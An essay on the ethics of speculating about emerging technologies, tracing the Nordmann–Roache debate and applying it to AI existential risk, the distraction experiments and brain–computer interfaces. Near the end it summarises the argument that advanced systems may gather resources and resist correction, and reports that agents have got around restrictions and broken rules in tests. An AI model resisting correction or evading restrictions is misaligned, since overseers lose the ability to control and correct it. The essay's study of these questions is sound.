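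King and colleagues had a better objection to the structure of Roache's argument. Roache reasoned that because some remote possibilities could do great harm or good, ethicists ought to find out which ones. King and colleagues answered that this would require ethicists to examine every possibility, however unlikely, and that there is no end to them. In practice people can dismiss most possibilities at a glance, but to do so they need at least a rough idea of what is likely. Roache herself accepted that some projects are too speculative to pursue. King and colleagues proposed a presumption in favour of current and imminent problems, which high enough stakes can outweigh.

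They added that the distribution of attention is a question of justice. People who are suffering now from famine, exploitation or poor health have a claim on the time of moral philosophers, who wrong them by spending it on imaginary problems. King and colleagues' main example is cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope that future doctors will revive them. If revival is possible, the frozen are patients, and ethicists should ask about consent and standards of care. Otherwise they are corpses, and ethicists should ask whether companies are defrauding their customers. King and colleagues would use likelihood to decide which questions to pursue, which seems sensible for cryonics. But the argument from justice would also count against much work on present technology, such as studies of the ethics of smart environments, which don't help the victims of famine either.

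### The reply from opportunity costs

Nordmann returned to the subject in 2009 with Arie Rip. They still accepted hypothetical cases but objected to the excess of speculation, which they blamed partly on a new market for nanoethics. The editors of a 2007 collection had argued that raising irrelevant concerns does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that the editors had overlooked what people neglect when they give their attention to one question instead of another.

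Nordmann and Rip's first example was ethicists' discussion of the privacy of people whose brain implants would transmit their thoughts. Nobody knew enough to predict how such devices would perform, because the brain adapts to an implant and other regions may take over a function. The scenarios also assumed that linguistics and cognitive psychology would advance as fast as sensors had. The second example came from medicine, where ethicists worried that new tests would reveal diseases that doctors could not treat. Nordmann and Rip thought it more important to ask whether the tests would reveal diseases at all, since more data is of little use until somebody establishes a causal link between a measurement and an illness. Few ethicists were studying the remote monitoring of patients, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

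These are good reasons to doubt particular forecasts but, like the examples in the 2007 paper, they don't show that one subject crowded out another. King and colleagues report a clearer case from stem cell research, where the debate about the moral status of embryos left little room for informed consent, the exploitation of women or the ownership of cell lines. Attention did run short there, but because of a current issue. Nordmann and Rip also didn't answer Roache's point about high stakes, and cited her only as someone who wanted early reflection on profound changes.

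They recommended that ethicists press for discussion of the "quality of promises", since few institutions hold people to account for the claims they make for nanotechnology. Ethicists could begin with how the media, university press offices and scientists describe it. They should also discuss particular nanotechnologies separately, because antibacterial surfaces and smaller semiconductors raise different questions. Roache could accept all of this, because anyone who wants to maximise value needs good estimates of what a technology will do, and checking promises is a way to get them.

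### Where the two sides differ

One real disagreement is about whether anyone can assign probabilities to such futures. Roache's reasoning requires at least a rough estimate, but Nordmann thought that the necessary knowledge was unavailable in principle. If he is right, the 1 percent in the example above is made up. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, explains that people usually define a risk as a probability multiplied by an impact, but here the probabilities are "sheer unknowns".

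The lack of an estimate causes trouble for both sides. A committee that gives the remote problem no time is acting as if its probability were negligible, and it has no more evidence for that than its opponents have for 1 percent. But if people may assume any small probability, whoever imagines the largest catastrophe will win the argument. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing ten billion lives has the same expected loss as 10 certain deaths. King and colleagues raised a version of this worry in discussing a lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider, whose opponents feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. They said that a rule against any activity with a non-zero chance of catastrophe would prohibit all chemical synthesis, because a new compound might conceivably destroy the ozone layer. This is a good argument against such bans, but it has less force against Roache,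 who was arguing only for considering the danger. Checking a collider's safety is a much smaller burden than doing without the collider.

The other disagreement is about whether debating a future makes it seem likelier, as Nordmann had earlier charged and repeated with Rip. If they were right, the debate would inflate the estimates that Roache's calculation needs. There is some reason for concern in research she cited in her own notes, indicating that people judge how likely a scenario is partly by how desirable, controllable and familiar it seems. A long debate makes a scenario familiar. But familiar dangers can also seem smaller, so experiments are needed to determine the direction of the effect.

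### Exploring the future and forecasting it

In 2010 Armin Grunwald, from whom Nordmann had taken the idea of vision assessment, proposed a compromise that accepted speculation about future technology on two conditions. People who speculate must first clarify what anyone knows about the future in question, and they must not present the result as applied ethics. He called such work "explorative philosophy" and included in it the interpretation of visions and the study of how people understand themselves.

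The label "explorative" addresses the if-and-then directly. Applied ethicists are supposed to tell people what to do, so a reader may take their analysis of thought-reading machines as advice. An explorative philosopher offers no such advice, so no "then we must" follows. But *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics* (Ferrari 2010) reports that Grunwald had also defended reflection on visions as a way to prepare for the worst case. Preparation requires somebody to decide when to move from exploring a danger to acting on it, and the label doesn't help with that decision.

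The Dutch philosopher Philip Brey wanted to keep the practical advice and improve the forecasts. In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012), he tried to avoid both idle speculation and silence. Silence is a problem, he explained in *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT*, because by the time everyone can see what a technology does, it is much harder and more expensive to change.

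Brey distinguished two approaches. In the *generic* approach, ethicists discuss only what nearly every use of a technology will involve. For example, people knew early in the development of nuclear energy that any reactor would produce radioactive waste. In the *forecasting* approach, ethicists also predict particular devices and how people will use them. Brey preferred forecasting because it identifies more issues, provided that the forecasts are reliable.

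His method, *anticipatory technology ethics*, has three levels: the technology itself, the devices that come out of it and the ways people use them. Ethicists ask engineers about the technology, then use existing forecasts, surveys and expert panels to predict the devices and their uses. They compare the predictions with a checklist of harms, rights, justice and well-being. To make this possible, they turn each value into a condition they can check. Information privacy, for example, becomes a person's ability to control access to personal information. Finally, they evaluate how serious each problem would be, how likely it is to matter in society and how it conflicts with other values.

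The method makes it easier to see where a forecast came from and to challenge it. Brey admitted that no forecasting method is secure, that forecasts will miss many devices and that some predicted devices may never appear. He criticised an earlier project for collecting predictions from government, academic and company texts without assessing them independently. His own method has a related weakness, because the engineers and other experts it consults often have an interest in their field's promises. He would balance them with historians and sociologists of technology, but he reported no test of whether such panels predict well.

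The Human Genome Project provides some evidence about both approaches. In a 1999 lecture, its leader Francis Collins described a hypothetical 23-year-old in 2010 who would take a battery of genetic tests and receive preventive drugs based on the results. King and colleagues point out that medicine had not reached that level by 2010. But the project spent 5 percent of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, including how employers and health insurers might use genetic information, and King and colleagues credit this work with helping to produce suitable guidelines and laws. The ethical work was useful even though the predicted timetable was wrong, which favours Brey's generic approach, since a genetic test reveals information that an insurer may want whether or not it leads to better drugs.

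Forecasters also have to account for changing values, which Nordmann considered one of the great obstacles to knowing a transformed future. Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding tried to include these changes in their forecasts. As Brey describes their method, they set out current moral beliefs about a technology, use past controversies to work out the likely arguments, and then judge which resolution is most plausible. They applied it to medical experiments on humans in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030. Brey objected that they were predicting what people will argue about, when an ethicist should ask what people ought to argue about. Predicting a change in values also adds another guess to those about the technology.

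### Checking the present

Ferrari saw a different problem in nanoethics. She found that many authors treated questions of justice and enhancement as questions about the size of a risk. An ethicist who does this can ask whether people will accept a technology's dangers, but not why anyone is developing it. She wanted ethicists to study the present and learn from past technologies instead of speculating about the future. *From Nano to Quantum* (Shelley-Egan and De Jong, 2025) recommends the same approach for quantum technology, where governments and companies have so far led the discussion. Ferrari's criticism applies to Roache too, because calculating an expected loss doesn't reveal who chose the technology or whether they had the right to. But a health ministry can't work out whether to prepare for the failure of antibiotics by studying present motives.

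*The value and pitfalls of speculation about science and technology in bioethics* (Racine, Martin and colleagues, 2014) discusses healthy people who take prescription stimulants to try to think better. The drugs already existed, but bioethicists were relying on assumptions about whether they worked, how safe they were and how many people took them. Racine and colleagues ask authors to state such assumptions openly, check them against research in other disciplines and take a broader view of the issue. Their example shows that speculation is not always about the distant future. Ethicists can also speculate about drugs that are already available, and they can correct this by looking up the evidence.

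### The argument since then

Recent defences of speculation often do not rely on forecasts. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, had already replied to Nordmann and Rip that speculative thinking can reveal values and questions that people would otherwise miss. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, develop this into a distinction between speculation as a tool and speculation as a subject in its own right.

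Their main example of the tool is the artificial placenta, which cannot yet replace pregnancy. One scholar they discuss imagines that if it arrived in today's health system, white women could choose whether to use it, while doctors would pressure black women into it. The story is meant to draw attention to inequalities in the care pregnant women receive now, so it can succeed even if nobody builds the device. This is a good answer to the complaint about scarce attention, but the evidence for the inequalities has to come from research on existing care. The imagined device only makes them more vivid. Johnson and Romanis also ask authors to say plainly that they are speculating, so that readers don't assume the technology is inevitable.

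Speculation as a subject in its own right is harder to defend in this way. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* (2020) criticises "mere possibility arguments", which defend speculative ethics because something might happen. A critic can often defeat such arguments by combining scientific knowledge with an analysis of the reasoning, even though they look hard to refute. Urueña proposes that a wide range of people examine and negotiate how plausible and desirable an imagined future is. Negotiation is a poor way to settle plausibility, which depends on facts that the participants may all have wrong, though it is a reasonable way to settle what a society wants.

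De Jong tries to settle the dispute by matching the method to the technology's maturity. She uses a nine-level scale, originally from NASA, that runs from basic research to a product on the market. At levels 1 to 3, ethicists should mostly examine the visions and promises surrounding a technology, as Nordmann and Grunwald recommend. From level 4 they can increasingly assess consequences, as Brey does, and by levels 7 to 9 this should be their main task. She calls this a rule of thumb and allows an exception for technologies whose consequences could be catastrophic, if there is some indication that they are feasible.

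The exception brings back Roache's argument where it matters most. It is also difficult to apply, because ethicists can't tell whether a technology might be catastrophic without first thinking about its consequences, which they are supposed to postpone under the scale. De Jong's own example is a large quantum computer that could break current encryption. In 2025 she placed quantum computing at levels 1 to 3, but thought this danger justified early attention. This case is unusually clear because mathematicians have known since the 1990s how such a machine would break widely used codes. The main uncertainty is whether and when engineers can build one, whereas with self-replicating nanomachines both the machine and its effects are uncertain.

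## The critique applied to AI risk, and the evidence since 2007

Nordmann charged in 2007 that Nick Bostrom treated the arrival and the absence of human-level AI as equally probable. That charge looks even weaker in light of Bostrom's earlier essay *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), which contains almost the same lines as the passage Nordmann criticized. The essay adds that in the absence of evidence "we should not rule out either alternative", and it concludes, without giving a numerical probability, that nobody has grounds for dismissing the possibility of machines with greater-than-human intelligence within 50 years.

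The essay also offers some evidence for the 50-year date. Bostrom compared computers with estimates of the brain's processing power, which ran as high as 100 billion MIPS (million instructions per second). IBM planned a machine of over 1 billion MIPS for about 2005. If speed then doubled every two years, the fastest supercomputer would be a hundred times faster in a little over 13 years and would reach the top estimate before 2019. This was a good forecast, since the fastest supercomputer in June 2018 performed about 120 million billion calculations a second, against 100 million billion in the top estimate, although the two figures count somewhat different operations.

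Bostrom had much less evidence about software. He argued that the problem must be soluble because human brains have solved it, and he suggested learning how the brain works or scanning a frozen brain with nanomachines and simulating it. Developers instead built today's language models by training networks on enormous amounts of text. This doesn't refute Bostrom, who had allowed for methods that nobody had thought of yet, but an ethicist who prepared for simulated brains would have prepared for the wrong machines.

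In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Nordmann criticised the idea of the singularity, a supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. He called it wishful thinking and denied that technical progress was speeding up. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, had lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change, apart from computing and reproductive medicine.

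This comparison depends on which inventions one counts, and Nordmann undercounted. He wrote that deaths from stroke continued "practically unabated", but the age-adjusted death rate from stroke in the United States had fallen by more than half since he was born. The argument also has little bearing on AI, because one technology can improve quickly while most others do not. Nordmann accepted that computing power had doubled every 18 to 24 months.

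Nordmann had a better objection to extending Moore's Law from computer chips to other fields. Chipmakers had kept the law true partly by planning and spending heavily to meet it, and nobody had a similar plan for the cognitive sciences. This is a sound general warning, but it applied less well to AI, where developers later found that language models improved fairly predictably as they added computing power and data. Faster hardware did translate into abilities that people had thought of as cognitive, though nobody could have known this from transistor counts in 2008.

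Nordmann also tried to explain why intelligent people believed such stories. He argued that experts are sceptical about extraordinary claims in their own discipline, but in large collaborations they have to take their partners' claims on trust. This explanation fits the current AI debate poorly, since some of the strongest warnings come from AI specialists, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

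### Foreshortening in research on AI risk

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) applied the critique to existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Nordmann had thanked Reinhard Heil in 2007 for comments on the original paper. The three researchers use Nordmann's term "foreshortening" for scenarios of runaway AI, which they think already influence governments. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a 2023 speech. California's legislature passed a bill addressing catastrophic harm from models that did not yet exist, but the governor vetoed it.

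To see what such warnings are based on, Bareis and colleagues searched two large databases of academic journals on 27 September 2024 for phrases such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI". They found 233 records, including 45 duplicates. They kept 110 articles after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full texts. At least two of the three researchers read each article to see how it defined AI, how it handled time and probability, and what social and material conditions it took into account.

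Many of the articles defined AI by comparing it with humans, often through games and benchmarks. A large share tied loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and tended to assume, without explaining how, that machines would acquire these. Numerical forecasts were common. Several articles cited a survey in which experts on average gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2061, and one author argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make speculation seem precise. They also found that almost no article discussed the chips, data centres, investment and politics on which any future AI depends.

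The finding about missing conditions is the most damaging, because Nordmann used "foreshortening" to mean skipping present conditions, and a whole literature appears to do this. But including such conditions would not necessarily make the danger look smaller. Bareis and colleagues praise the philosopher David Thorstad for pointing out that any path to better AI will "eventually" meet limits of resources and physics. It surely will, but those limits matter to the argument only if AI meets them before it becomes dangerous.

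The finding about consciousness is less important, because the main argument for existential risk doesn't assume that machines are conscious. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out that argument in steps. People cannot specify exactly what they want a system to do. Staying in operation and gathering resources would help a system achieve almost any goal. If the system also becomes far more capable than humans, it may successfully resist correction. Any of these steps may be wrong.

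Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures in these articles are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. Their evidence does not establish this, since authors can argue badly for something that is true. The sample is also narrow. They chose indexed journals as a sign of rigour, but acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate and that their databases do not cover every view. They excluded articles that did not focus mainly on existential risk, which probably removed most experiments on how existing systems behave. Their search ended in September 2024, so it missed the evidence from 2025 and 2026.

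### The technological horizon

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, defended looking ahead in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He cited Nordmann's paper as an early version of complaints that critics now make about AI, and he accepted some of them. He thinks much existential risk theory is deterministic, because theorists deduce the end of human life from a machine's properties without asking what sort of world it will enter. He says people made the same mistake when they predicted that the internet would inevitably trap everyone in echo chambers.

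Lazar's remedy is to stay within a *technological horizon*, the range of possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from what they now know about AI and society. Ethicists should consider plausible extensions of today's systems, hold the social setting roughly fixed, and ask which features of those systems would make good or bad outcomes more likely, without trying to predict the overall result. His main example is the AI agent, a system that carries out complex tasks without direct supervision. In April 2025 he declined to predict whether agents would stall, match a competent computer user or surpass people in every respect. But he thought they could concentrate power further, because large platform companies already dominated the economy that agents would enter.

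This is close to what Nordmann later called the future in the trivial sense, a later moment in the world as we know it. Lazar and Nordmann disagree more about how urgent the work is. Lazar holds that ethicists especially need to anticipate a technology when progress is fast, discoveries can reach society quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some way to influence them beforehand. He admits that the speed of adoption is disputed, but notes that software companies can reach billions of people with an update. By 2010, Facebook could apply new research on predicting clicks to 700 million users within months. He also thinks ethicists can influence AI more than they could influence nanotechnology or cloning, because developers can build values and safeguards into AI systems.

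Lazar cites biased algorithms to show that anticipation works. Researchers demonstrated that machine learning could discriminate against minorities when organisations used it carelessly in decisions, and they proposed remedies. He argues that discrimination by algorithms has done less harm than the literature might have led people to fear because the researchers intervened early. This is plausible, but he doesn't provide a way to tell how much harm would have occurred without them. The example also doesn't count against Nordmann, who wanted ethicists to study technology that already works. Lazar's cases include Google's racist labelling of photographs and facial recognition that worked less well for some groups, and people found both faults in working systems.

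Lazar also dismisses the worry about hype too quickly. He says that conditional projections "cannot plausibly contribute to AI hype", but Nordmann complained that readers and writers lose track of the condition. Even if an author keeps the "if" in every sentence, a newspaper can drop it from the headline.

The horizon is hardest to apply to what Lazar calls transformative AI, which would rapidly change almost every part of society. He suspects that it lies within the horizon, because it will probably resemble current systems in design, come from the same companies and arrive in a world much like ours. If so, people can already influence how it is built and prepare procedures for its arrival. But the technology would then start to change that world, and many of the questions people most want answered are about what happens afterwards. Lazar recognises the difficulty and suggests, among other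 things, tracing step by step how AI could turn present institutions into new ones. Each step would need its own evidence and would add to the uncertainty.

### Experiments on distraction

In the debate about AI, Nordmann's point that concern is scarce has become the charge that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Bareis and colleagues argue that resources spent on one imagined future inevitably come from another future or from a present problem. Lazar replies that it is an empirical question whether advocacy for one cause takes attention from another.

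*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split between the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

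Headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 points. Whatever they had read, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

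One result, from the second experiment, pointed the other way. People who read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which is indistinguishable from no difference. The reported p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a true fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

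These experiments are good evidence against the idea that alarming headlines make people forget present harms. But participants could rate every danger highly, whereas a research funder with a fixed budget has to choose among them. Reactions to five headlines also can't show how research money or legislation has shifted over several years. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes put the result more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

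The evidence on policy is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues found the charge of distraction largely unsupported. They note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI addressed bias and fraud. These examples show that politicians still attended to present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that there are some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried about bias might prioritise cleaning training data, which might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

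Campaigners may have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### What became of the brain–computer forecast

The forecast that paralysed patients might communicate at about the speed of speech by 2020 was wrong, but progress was still rapid. In 2021 researchers at Stanford University and partner institutions reported that a paralysed man had typed 90 characters a minute by imagining that he was writing by hand. That is about 15 words a minute, a tenth of the speed of speech but about four times the speed projected by a straight line through the 2002 and 2006 figures. In 2023 a Stanford group reported that a woman who could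 no longer speak intelligibly had communicated at 62 words a minute, using implants that recorded her brain activity as she tried to speak. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got about one word in four wrong.

In his 2008 article, Nordmann had called the great concentration that patients needed "the critical limit". He thought overcoming it would require far more knowledge of how particular thoughts relate to processes in the brain. The engineers made most of this progress without such knowledge, by decoding the brain's commands to the muscles used for writing and speaking.

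A result closer to mind-reading came in 2025, when Stanford researchers reported that they had decoded *inner speech*, words that four people with severe paralysis imagined saying without trying to move. At best the system got 74 percent of the words right. It also picked up some words that nobody had asked the participants to imagine, such as numbers they counted silently during a task. The researchers saw a risk to privacy and tested two safeguards. They trained a decoder to ignore inner speech, and they had a participant imagine a password to switch the system on.

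The ethicists who raised mental privacy early, which was one of Nordmann's examples of the if-and-then, had identified a real issue. But the safeguards came from people who had a working device and could see which signals it leaked. This supports his advice to wait for a definite problem, at least when researchers can find a fault while testing a device on a few volunteers and correct it before it affects many people. It doesn't support waiting when the first serious failure may be irreversible, as Swoboda and colleagues say it could be with superintelligent AI.

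### AI as a funded programme

Advanced AI now easily passes Nordmann's test of underwriting currently funded research, so by his own criterion Bostrom's subject is no longer a distraction. Swoboda and colleagues cite figures showing that funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion, and the sums have grown much larger since. Some companies say they intend to build superintelligence.

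The funding means that companies should have to defend the promise of superintelligence now, even though the funding does not make superintelligence likely. Lazar argues, for example, that a company promising to build "safe" superintelligence should explain how the public would keep meaningful democratic control over it, because a system could be safe in the company's sense and still take decisions out of people's hands. Asking for that explanation is effectively vision assessment.

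Whether the promise is credible is a separate question, and there is more evidence on it now than Nordmann had in 2007. Lazar recalls that in mid-2022 people commonly described AI as a patchwork of narrow and brittle skills. He thinks that until *reasoning models* arrived, one could still argue that language models had a ceiling, because they used the same amount of computation on every word and could not easily go back and correct a mistake. Reasoning models can spend longer on hard problems and reconsider earlier steps, which weakened both arguments. In 2025 he left open how agents would develop, and they have not stalled since. Companies now use them for long software tasks with little supervision, and developers have published cases of their own agents getting around restrictions.

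These cases involve existing technology, so studying them requires no "if." The argument from these cases to human extinction is still conditional, because it depends on how far AI's abilities grow and whether safeguards keep up. Researchers can measure how quickly AI systems improve and how often they break rules in tests, but they have no established theory for calculating what comes next, unlike in Nordmann's example of global warming.
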